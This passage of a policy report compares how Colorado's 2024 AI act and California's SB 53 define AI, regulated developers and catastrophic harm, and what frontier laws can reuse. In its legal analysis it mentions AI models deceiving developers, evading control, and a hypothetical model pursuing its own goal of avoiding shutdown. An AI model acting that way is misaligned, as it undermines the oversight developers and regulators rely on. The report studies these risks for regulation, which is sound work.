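# Reusing definitions and legal machinery from earlier AI laws in frontier AI regulation

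## What earlier AI laws regulate and what a frontier law needs

Frontier AI regulation addresses catastrophic risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models. It follows a longer series of laws about harms that AI already causes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) dates the first state rules on automated decisions to California in 2018. It also mentions a Utah law that requires chatbots in many settings to identify themselves as synthetic. Someone drafting a frontier law today can therefore draw on existing definitions of AI, duties to publish information, staffed agencies and forms for reporting problems, though it is less clear how much of this material fits the new purpose.

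Present-harm AI laws target harms such as discrimination, deepfakes or undisclosed chatbots, while frontier laws target mass casualties or enormous financial losses that a very capable model might contribute to. The first group is far larger. MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislatures, tracked 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. Of these, 320 dealt with deepfakes and 33 were broad consumer-protection bills. Only about a dozen, in nine states, dealt with what the firm calls AI safety.

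### One law of each kind

Colorado's 2024 act on AI in consequential decisions is a good example of a present-harm law. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defined a consequential decision as one that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got a job, a loan, schooling, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to give each employer documentation on the training data and the software's known limits. The employer would have had to assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants that software was helping to decide. A rejected applicant would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, in most cases, an appeal. Both companies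 would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024) notes that lawmakers delayed these duties from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Lawmakers have since replaced the act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead regulates developers of frontier models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.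 The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it.

Colorado's act and SB 53 can apply to the same company and still barely overlap, because Colorado's duties depended on what someone did with a system, whereas SB 53's depend on how much computation went into making the model. A small model that ranks job applicants fell under Colorado's act but falls outside SB 53. A frontier model that its developer uses only inside the company, and that decides nothing about anyone's job or loan, fell outside Colorado's act. SB 53 expressly covers that internal use by requiring large developers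 to send the state summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it poses, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

### Five parts that both kinds of law need

Any AI law has to settle five things: how it defines AI, whom it regulates and what fact brings them under the law (the trigger), what they must disclose, who enforces the law, and how the government learns of incidents. The table shows how drafters in Colorado and California settled each one.

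| Part | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Much the same wording, applied to a "model" |
| Regulated party and trigger | Developers and deployers of systems that weigh in consequential decisions | Developers of models above a compute threshold, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold |
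| Disclosure duties | Documentation for deployers, public statements, notices to consumers | A published risk framework, a transparency report with each new model, confidential summaries for the state |
| Enforcer | The attorney general alone | The attorney general alone, for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident channel | Notice to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

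In the table, the definition of AI and the enforcer look almost interchangeable between the two laws, but the trigger does not carry over at all. Incident reporting carries over in part. Both laws set a deadline and name a recipient, but the events differ. A developer in Colorado had to give notice after a deployed system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. One kind of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 requires no victim and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

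### From Colorado to Illinois

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act on May 17, 2024. The National Law Review reported that he had reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have put duties on model developers, computing cluster operators and auditors, and it included a "kill switch" for full shutdown. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which appeared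 in June 2025.

After the veto, MultiState expected bills like Colorado's to dominate 2025. Those bills stalled, and Colorado postponed its own act. The frontier approach returned in a lighter form with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on frontier AI and notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

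New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected in her memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the resulting law "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

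Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the act borrows many core obligations from the California and New York statutes. The main new requirement is independent safety audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first of its kind. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later.

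The best-documented borrowing is by one frontier law from an earlier one. CSIS traces even the compute threshold to an earlier frontier measure, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. California could copy the text of Colorado's act, but it had no record of how that text worked, because no company had yet had to comply with the act's duties when SB 53 came into force.

### Four kinds of reuse

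"Reuse" covers several different things a drafter can do with an earlier law, and the savings and risks vary with the method.

- **Copied words:** the drafter repeats earlier text, as New York's lawmakers did when they aligned key definitions in the RAISE Act with California's.
- **A cross-reference:** the drafter points to text that stays where it is, as in Colorado's act, where "trade secret" has the meaning that another Colorado statute gives it.
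- **A borrowed office:** the legislature gives an existing agency new work. California's Department of Technology, which already inventories the state's high-risk automated decision systems, must now also review SB 53's main definitions every year.
- **A borrowed procedure:** the drafter follows a method from another field, as in SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, a period also found in rules on data breaches.

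Copying is the easiest form of reuse, but it is also the hardest to prove. Colorado's act and SB 53 define AI in closely matching language, but their drafters may have taken it from a common source. Copied words can also change meaning in a new law. In Colorado's act, "deploy" meant to use a high-risk system, while in SB 53 it means to make a frontier model available to a third party. A drafter who copied a Colorado duty on "deployment" into a frontier law without noticing this difference would accidentally exclude or include internal use.

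A cross-reference avoids repeating an older statute's text, but it makes the newer statute rely on the older one. A later amendment to the older statute may change the newer one too, depending on how a state's courts read such references. SB 53's whistleblower protections combine a cross-reference with a borrowed procedure. The chapter bars frontier developers from contracts that would stop employees from making disclosures already protected under an existing section of the Labor Code, and it lets employees use a hotline that the code already provides for. California's drafters still had to specify which employees the chapter covers and what sort of danger they may report.

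A legislature that reuses an existing office gets its staff, budget and legal powers, but not necessarily people who understand the subject. New York used its Department of Financial Services but still created a new AI office inside it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Two claims about what earlier laws do to later ones

One view is that earlier AI laws make frontier rules easier to write. In its strongest form, the argument is that every AI law requires some work that only has to be done once. Legislators have to argue out what counts as AI. An agency has to hire people and learn whom to call at each company, and the companies have to appoint staff, keep records and get used to filing them. With a present-harm law, this work happens while the stakes are modest. When a frontier law follows, its drafters can spend their time on the few parts that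 are new, and the companies already have people who know how to comply.

Sheehan (2023) states this view most clearly in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, which examines successive rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic content (2022) and generative AI (2023, in draft). The 2021 rules created a registry in which developers file a security self-assessment and information on how they train and use their algorithms. The next two sets of rules required filings to the same registry. Sheehan calls such tools "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later rule easier to build. He adds that officials, who reportedly showed little grasp of technical details in their first meetings with companies, gained know-how in the process. Bommasani and colleagues offer narrower support, suggesting that existing authorities may be able to deal with some of the risks that incident reports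 reveal without new AI-specific powers.

This is reasonable evidence that a filing system can serve more than one law. It is weaker evidence about frontier law, since information control was a central aim of all three Chinese measures and Sheehan did not measure how much work reuse saved. In the United States, the claim is mostly implicit. Lawmakers act on it whenever they start from another state's text, but few have explained why a discrimination or deepfake law should make a catastrophic-risk law easier to develop.

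The opposing view is that early definitions fix a way of seeing AI that is unsuited to catastrophic risk. A definition sets which products a law covers, but it also carries assumptions about what counts as harm and when a duty begins. Colorado's act assumed a harm that falls on an identifiable person, through a decision, once a system is in use. Under its definition of an "intentional and substantial modification", a change to a system qualified only if it created a new foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A developer could have trained a model further until it gave expert help with a biological weapon, and the change would not have counted. In the strongest version of the argument, such wording then becomes hard to change because agencies write rules around it, companies build their compliance programs on it, and legislators who believe they have already dealt with AI see little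 reason to reopen the subject. This is called lock-in, where an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even when people know of a better one.

Support for this claim is also mostly indirect. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early design and governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies", a lesson they draw from the early history of the internet. But they are writing about technology policy in general, to argue for building safety in early. They do not blame definitions in present-harm laws, so applying their warning to Colorado's wording is an inference, though a plausible one.

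China offers a partial test of both claims. Regulators finished their rules on synthetic content on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered most generative AI, but regulators had written them with deepfakes in mind. Sheehan explains that a duty to label content makes sense for a fake video but does much less about a chatbot's text, and that the rules covered only services provided through the internet. The framing did fit badly, but it did not last. By April 2023 the regulators had published a draft that covered almost the same applications, addressed different concerns and kept the registry. They had to replace the definition but could reuse the registry, which suggests that the two claims may hold for different parts of a law. The case is weaker evidence about lock-in than it looks, because a Chinese agency can issue a new regulation on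 its own authority. In an American state, replacing a poor statutory definition ordinarily requires another bill, which must pass two chambers and be signed by the governor.

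## Choosing a legal definition of artificial intelligence

The definition of AI looks like the easiest part of an earlier law to reuse. SB 53's definition is identical to one that California adopted in 2024 through AB 2885, which gave several existing state laws a common meaning of "artificial intelligence". AB 2885 adapted a text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, and took one word from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

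### From the OECD to SB 53

The OECD published its first definition of an AI system in 2019. Congress followed it closely in a 2020 definition, now in the U.S. Code (2024), and NIST adapted it for a 2023 framework on managing AI risk. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. California's drafters started from the revised version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeats the definition they wrote. The table breaks the versions into their parts.

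| Part | Federal law, 2020 | NIST, 2023 | OECD, 2023 | AB 2885 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Engineered or machine-based system | Machine-based system | Engineered or machine-based system |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "A given set", source unstated | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Operation | Makes outputs; a second sentence adds perceiving, modeling and inferring | Generates outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | As in the OECD's text |
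| Outputs listed | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, as examples | The same plus content, as examples | None |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Systems operate at varying levels | Systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness | The system "varies in its level of autonomy" |

"Engineered" comes from NIST. The committee's staff thought "machine-based" might eventually be too narrow, and gave the example of organoid intelligence, a field that tries to compute with biological matter instead of silicon. The OECD added "infers" to emphasize the role of input. An image-recognition system, for example, infers when it passes a picture's pixels through a neural network and computes a label. The OECD also added "content" to its list of outputs to clarify that the definition covers generative AI.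 California dropped the list, which probably changes nothing, because the OECD's items were only examples.

SB 53 copied AB 2885's definition of AI, including a flaw in the clause on autonomy. The OECD's 2019 definition described systems that "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD changed this wording because it could be read to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time, and its 2023 text makes clear that autonomy varies between systems. A committee amendment to AB 2885, meant to align the bill with international definitions, then defined AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which is the reading the OECD had just tried to rule out. Taken literally, this excludes any system with a fixed level of autonomy. A court is unlikely to accept that result, since the staff analysis explains that AI comes at various levels of complexity and that the definition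 should cover them all.

The dates also help explain why Colorado's definition of AI is so similar to California's. *Lineage Entries* (Custis, Walker and colleagues), a collection of short histories of AI definitions, dates the introduction of Colorado's bill to April 10, 2024. California's AB 2885 already had an OECD-based definition in its April 1 version, so California did not need Colorado's text. The two states seem to have drawn on the same source.

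The wording probably reached SB 53 through the vetoed SB 1047. In April 2024, SB 1047 still had its own variant of the OECD definition. By June, it had AB 2885's wording, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) records. Governor Newsom did not sign AB 2885 until September 28, according to the Workplace Privacy Report, so the standard definition was spreading before it became law. SB 942, a bill on tracing AI-generated content, made the same change. Its April version referred to "human-defined objectives", but the enacted law, in the California Code's *Section 22757.1* (2024), has the AB 2885 text.

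### Why California wanted a single definition

In April 2024, the committee counted 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" introduced so far in California's 2023–2024 session, up from 13 in the previous session. The staff warned of "63 competing definitions". Several laws already in force used the term without defining it. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that case-by-case definitions would inevitably conflict, which would leave companies unsure whether a law covered them and might leave Californians unprotected.

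That number overstates the problem. The analysis lists 37 related bills, and 25 of them used the term without defining it. Of the 12 that defined it, eight referred to "human-defined objectives" (including Bauer-Kahan's own AB 2930), two referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", and two described AI as something that mimics or simulates human thinking. The bills therefore contained about three definitions, with variations, and the larger group without one would have left the courts to decide what the term meant. The practical choice was mostly whether the law should say who sets a system's objectives.

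The California Legislature's *AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) put its definition of "artificial intelligence" in a section of the Government Code about automated decision systems, and added pointers to it in other laws. One of these laws requires social media companies to report, among other things, whether employees, users or AI software flagged a piece of content. The California Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024) limits the definition to "purposes of this section", so any other law that uses it has to point to it or repeat it.

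SB 53 copies the Government Code's definition instead of referring to it. An amendment to the Government Code would therefore leave SB 53 unchanged, and SB 53's definition would last longer than the original, which was due to expire in 2029. As a result, California may again have two definitions. Referring to a definition in another law can also cause problems. Congress first defined AI in a defense act for fiscal year 2019 and then adopted the OECD-style wording in 2020. Nathan Walker, a contributor to Custis and colleagues, notes that a 2022 federal act and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the older definition, which he considers an error.

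### Systems with goals that nobody set

The phrase "human-defined objectives" matters more in a frontier law than in a discrimination law, because frontier laws are partly about the risk of losing control of a model. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025), a review of 100 legal and policy texts from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, argues that the phrase excludes the systems regulators should worry about most. Suppose a company trains a model to do its accounts, and the model comes to pursue a different objective, such as preventing anyone from shutting it down. No human defined that objective, so a law limited to systems that pursue human-defined objectives would stop covering the model just as it became dangerous.

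Weitzel thinks the OECD's newer phrase has the same defect. He reads an implicit objective as one that an explicit objective suggests or implies. He bases this reading on a dictionary and on the law of agency, where an agent's implied authority covers what the principal would reasonably want. On this reading, a goal that conflicts with the company's instructions is neither explicit nor implicit.

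Both arguments are weaker than they look. The federal text describes a machine-based system that "can", for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The word "can" refers to ability, and the accounting model is still able to do the accounts, whatever else it is doing, so it still meets the definition. People also set the objective it was trained on. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who wrote the entry on the OECD's revision in Custis and colleagues, points out that training uses an objective function, a mathematical expression that a developer generally specifies. She adds that a person still has a role in defining goals even where a system works out intermediate ones. On this view, a model that has gone wrong still had human-defined objectives but pursued them badly.

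The OECD gives "implicit" a wider meaning than Weitzel does. Its explanation of the 2023 edit says an objective may be implicit when a system can learn new objectives. It also mentions language models, which acquire objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The explanation has a disclaimer that it represents its authors' opinions, so a court could give it limited weight. The staff analysis of AB 2885 also supports the wider meaning, since it contrasts definitions limited to human-defined goals with those that acknowledge AI capable of determining its own.

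SB 53 gives another reason to reject the narrow reading. The act's list of catastrophic incidents includes a frontier model evading the control of its developer or user. If a model stopped being an "artificial intelligence model" whenever it pursued an unauthorized goal, that item would cover very little. The act also places its duties on the developer, which becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the model, well before anyone could know what goals the model will end up with.

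So the exclusion would probably fail in court. But a well-funded defendant could still argue for it, and a drafter can rule that argument out with no downside. NIST's wording refers to "a given set of objectives" and does not specify where they come from, which is why Weitzel prefers it. AB 2885's drafters took "engineered" from the NIST text but kept the OECD's "explicit or implicit".

Other writers would rather keep people in the definition. Christine Custis mentions Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method in which AI models guide another model's development by applying principles that humans wrote, so humans define the objectives only indirectly. Walker proposes "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" for federal law. That wording would cover constitutional AI and keep human responsibility visible, but Weitzel's objection about a goal that no human set even indirectly would still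 apply. Mitchell dislikes the 2023 edit because it removes the developers and makes AI seem to exist apart from human creation. Her concern is reasonable for a definition that has to stand alone, but a frontier law identifies the responsible company in separate clauses.

### A model defined as a system

A more basic oddity is that SB 53 defines an AI model with words that the OECD wrote for an AI system. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how an input becomes an output. A system combines one or more models with other software into a working whole. In an agent that books business travel, for example, a language model chooses each next step. Ordinary software gives the model a web browser, a payment card and a record of past trips, and a filter blocks purchases above a set price. The agent as a whole is the system, and the model is one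 part of it that may also be running inside thousands of other products.

SB 1047 used AB 2885's words to define "artificial intelligence" and separately regulated certain AI models. It dealt with agents through additional definitions. Giving a model access to tools, or integrating it into other software, was a "post-training modification", and a copy modified this way was a "covered model derivative". SB 53 has no such category. It applies AB 2885's words directly to "artificial intelligence model", and a July 2025 committee analysis shows that the bill already did so by that month. Read literally, this definition makes the whole travel agent an AI model, because the agent is an engineered system that infers outputs from inputs.

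This probably does not bring any new company under the act. If a start-up licensed a frontier model and built the travel agent around it, the start-up would not be covered even if the entire agent counted as a frontier model, because SB 53 regulates the person who trained the model with more than the threshold amount of computation, and the start-up trained nothing. The original developer remains covered, even if it argues that a file of weights is not a "system" because it does nothing until other software runs it. The act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "in a frontier model" and treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if death or injury results. Those provisions make little sense unless the weights are part of the model.

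The mismatch could affect when a developer must publish a transparency report, which SB 53 requires with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Suppose the developer adds the browser and the payment card but leaves the weights alone. If "model" means the trained component, the model hasn't changed and no report is due. If it means the system, the developer may have made a substantial modification, and arguably should report it, because a model that can spend money poses different risks from one that only writes text.

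The rest of the act favors the narrower meaning. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Both clauses treat the other software as separate from the model. SB 53 also requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. So developers will answer the question first, and a dispute would arise only if the attorney general disagreed with one of them.

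There is also a practical reason to prefer the narrower meaning. None of the laws and policies that Weitzel reviewed defines "system", and he doubts that courts could work out where one ends. He imagines an app for hiring outdoor workers that needs a weather app to estimate how many to hire. If everything the hiring app depends on is part of its system, the rules on hiring also cover the weather app and, by the same logic, most of the internet. Weitzel sees an advantage in compute-based rules because they address models, which avoids this problem. SB 53 is a compute-based rule, but its definition reintroduces the word "system". A drafter who wants to reuse the text could follow SB 1047 in using AB 2885's words to define AI, then define a model separately as the trained component of an AI system.

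### How little the base definition decides

AB 2885's definition is extremely broad. A quarter of the jurisdictions in Weitzel's survey use definitions that he thinks would cover a sundial, which is engineered and turns an input (the angle of the sun) into new information (the hour). The word "infer" is supposed to exclude such things, but he sees no way it could. No known machine can infer if that requires conscious reasoning, and if it only requires deriving new information from old, a chart that converts cups to liters qualifies. Mitchell gives a more realistic example, the traditional weather forecast, which a computer derives from sensor readings and the equations of physics. She also finds the definition too narrow in places, because rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA do not obviously infer anything. California's committee staff believed that inference "fundamentally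 separates" AI from other software, although they wrote a page earlier in the same analysis that AI is not fundamentally different from other computer functions.

The breadth of AB 2885's definition is nearly harmless in SB 53, because the act adds further tests. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, which excludes the sundial and the physics-based forecast. It must also be general in its output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which excludes a program trained on past data only to forecast the weather. A small general-purpose chatbot passes these tests but falls below the compute threshold. If the legislature replaced AB 2885's words with "computer program", SB 53 would almost certainly cover the same companies.

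The bill's last months are consistent with this. According to a committee analysis from September 2025, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed several other definitions. The parties bargained over the clauses that decided who was covered but kept the wording that defined an AI model.

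The extra tests can only narrow the base definition. They can remove a sundial that it wrongly includes, but they can't add a model that pursues its own goals if the base definition wrongly excludes it. It therefore makes sense for a frontier law to start with the widest base definition available and narrow it elsewhere. AB 2885's staff had the same method in mind when they described the definition as a starting point for bills that would add their own limits.

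The wording of the definition matters more in laws with fewer additional tests. Under the social media law that AB 2885 amended, the definition helps determine whether a company must report that AI flagged a post. If the company uses a simple list of banned words, its report depends on whether that list "infers" anything, which is open to question.

### Criteria and complaints

The criteria that writers propose for a good definition conflict with one another. The AB 2885 analysis quotes the Congressional Research Service, which wants a definition broad enough to still apply as AI develops but narrow enough for companies to know whether the law affects them. Weitzel adds that judges must be able to apply the terms without deciding what thinking is, which is a reason to avoid "infer" and any comparison with human intelligence. He also wants the definition to rely on features that indicate danger.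 "Recommendations", a common item in lists of outputs, is a poor indicator because a film suggestion from Netflix is a recommendation, while a program that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend may recommend nothing and do far more harm.

Weitzel and Walker disagree about whether a legal definition should name a technique. Walker praises the federal definition because it names no method and so can still apply if the technology changes. Weitzel would have a law aimed at powerful systems refer to machine learning, and would accept excluding older, rule-based programs because none of them is among the most capable. SB 53 has elements of both approaches, since its base definition names no technique but its definition of a foundation model requires training. Weitzel also doubts that a single definition can be useful in every area of law. This is a serious objection to AB 2885 if its definition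 has to set the scope of each law that uses it, but a much weaker one if each law adds its own tests.

Businesses often complain that AI bills rest on vague, broad definitions. CalChamber's *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025), from the California Chamber of Commerce, makes this complaint about SB 7, which regulated automated decisions about workers, and AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots. It objects to the terms that triggered duties, which in SB 7, for example, covered even minor employment-related decisions. It does not object to AB 2885's definition of AI, and nobody had registered opposition to AB 2885 when the committee heard it in April 2024. Walker reports that a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI has recommended the OECD's definition to legislators, but Mitchell knows of no practitioners in industry who use it and does not think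 it is well accepted there. They can both be right, because a company may find a definition useless for engineering and still prefer one familiar definition to many different ones. The complaint about vagueness is stronger where a broad term directly triggers a duty, as in SB 7, and much weaker for SB 53.

The later frontier laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, borrow from California, but this does not show that either adopted AB 2885's definition of AI word for word. A company that wants to know whether it is covered in all three states will learn much more from comparing the thresholds for models and developers than from comparing the definitions of AI.

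## Defining the regulated companies, models and harms

Colorado and California defined AI in nearly the same words but built very different laws on that definition. Colorado's drafters started with decisions about people and worked back to the companies behind those decisions, while California's started with the amount of computation used to train a model. A drafter of a frontier law can reuse some of Colorado's approach to dividing responsibility between companies, but very little of its wording on which companies have duties.

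### Colorado's chain of definitions

Colorado's 2024 act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as the use of an AI system resulting in unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. Its duties applied without proof of such harm, and most covered any "high-risk" system, meaning one that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. For example, a score that a recruiter only glances at would qualify if it could change who gets an interview.

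The drafters then excluded some systems from the high-risk category, such as those intended for a narrow procedural task. They also excluded a list of technologies unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list includes calculators, spreadsheets, video games, and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit discriminatory or harmful content. It is nearly circular, since a calculator that plays no part in a consequential decision was never high-risk. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) suggests that the sponsor included the list to win support and avoid complaints that the law was too broad.

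Deployers and developers had duties, and a company could be both. A deployer was anyone doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system. A developer was anyone doing business there who developed an AI system or "intentionally and substantially" modified one.

Company size mattered very little under Colorado's act. Rice and colleagues point out that state privacy laws usually apply only to companies above some level of revenue or data collection, whereas Colorado's act had no such minimum. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk-management program, impact assessments and public statement, but only if it met further conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. An exempt deployer still owed consumers reasonable care, notices and appeals. Small developers had no equivalent exemption.

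The law that replaced this scheme keeps much of its structure. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers and deployers will have duties from January 2027 if their technology materially influences a consequential decision. The technology must process personal data and produce output that helps to make a decision about an individual. This ties the law even more closely to decisions about particular people, so it is no better a starting point for a frontier law than the old one.

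### SB 53's chain of definitions

SB 53's definitions start with the model. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that spends 8×10^25 operations on the original training run and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

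A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. Because intended computing power counts, the act covers a company from the first day of a training run planned to pass the threshold. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each model it releases and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones must also publish a risk framework and send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments.

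SB 53 uses computation and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and catastrophic risk to define what those companies look for. In Colorado, by contrast, consequential decisions helped determine which companies were covered. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime (murder, assault, extortion or theft), or evasion of control.

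The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis connects the definition to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine. The analysis also mentions an amendment under which a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

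The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal a total of $2 billion, the losses would exceed the damage threshold, but the definition would probably not apply. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about catastrophes, and laws on present harms can deal with the fraud.

An earlier 2025 version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's RAISE bill, before it was rewritten, treated causation more narrowly. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

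### Three cases under both laws

The table applies both laws to three cases. It treats Colorado's 2024 act as if it had taken effect, and it assumes that the frontier developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Case | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A résumé-screening tool from a vendor with 12 employees | Covers the vendor as developer once it supplies the tool, and the employer as deployer once it uses the tool, because the tool affects hiring | Covers nobody, because the tool is narrow and far below the compute threshold |
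| A released frontier model | Requires the developer to disclose that a consumer chatbot is AI; most other duties depend on someone using the model in consequential decisions | Covers the developer from the start of training, with a transparency report due by release |
| An unreleased frontier model used only by its developer | Covers nobody, unless the developer uses the model for something like its own hiring | Covers the developer from the start of training, with regular summaries to the state |

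The résumé tool is the easy case. Colorado's act covered the vendor despite its small size because a biased ranking can keep someone from getting a job, no matter how many people built the software. SB 53 does not cover the vendor, which is equally reasonable because the tool cannot plausibly help anyone kill 50 people.

Colorado's act is harder to apply to a released frontier model. A general-purpose chatbot was not high-risk when its developer released it, but an employer could make it a factor in hiring by pasting in résumés and asking for the best five. The employer would then be a deployer, but the developer's position would be less clear. The act defined a high-risk system by what it did when deployed, which suggests that a customer could make the developer's product high-risk. But the developer's duty of care covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses", so a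 contract that prohibited use in hiring might have left little for that duty to cover.

An earlier version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), required developers of general-purpose models to create and maintain specified documentation, but the signed act does not. A December 2024 redline from BSA, a software industry group, would have narrowed the act further by limiting the high-risk category to systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. Most general-purpose models would then have fallen outside the category, even if customers used them for such decisions.

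The laws differ most clearly on unreleased models. Colorado's act covered some internal use, because it defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. A frontier developer that screened its own job applicants with an unreleased model would have been a deployer. But if it used the same model to write code, run experiments or search for software vulnerabilities, it would have made no consequential decision and had no duties under the act. The act also exempted research, testing and development before a system's release or deployment, except for testing under real-world conditions. That exemption does little harm in a discrimination law, because a model still in development doesn't decide real loan applications. A frontier law that copied it would exempt the period in which a model might first deceive its developer or escape its controls.

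Colorado's act also waived the developer's documentation duties if the developer was the only deployer, because there was no other company to inform. SB 53 does roughly the opposite by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. According to the committee's analysis, this is because the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, when no transparency report is due. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries.

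SB 1047 would have gone further, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), by requiring a developer to assess a model for critical harms before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred any other use, even inside the company. SB 53 kept internal use as a trigger but reduced the duty to planning and reporting. The EU's AI Act generally applies only once a company places a model on the market, so a drafter who wants to cover internal use will find better wording in the California texts.

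### Where the compute threshold came from

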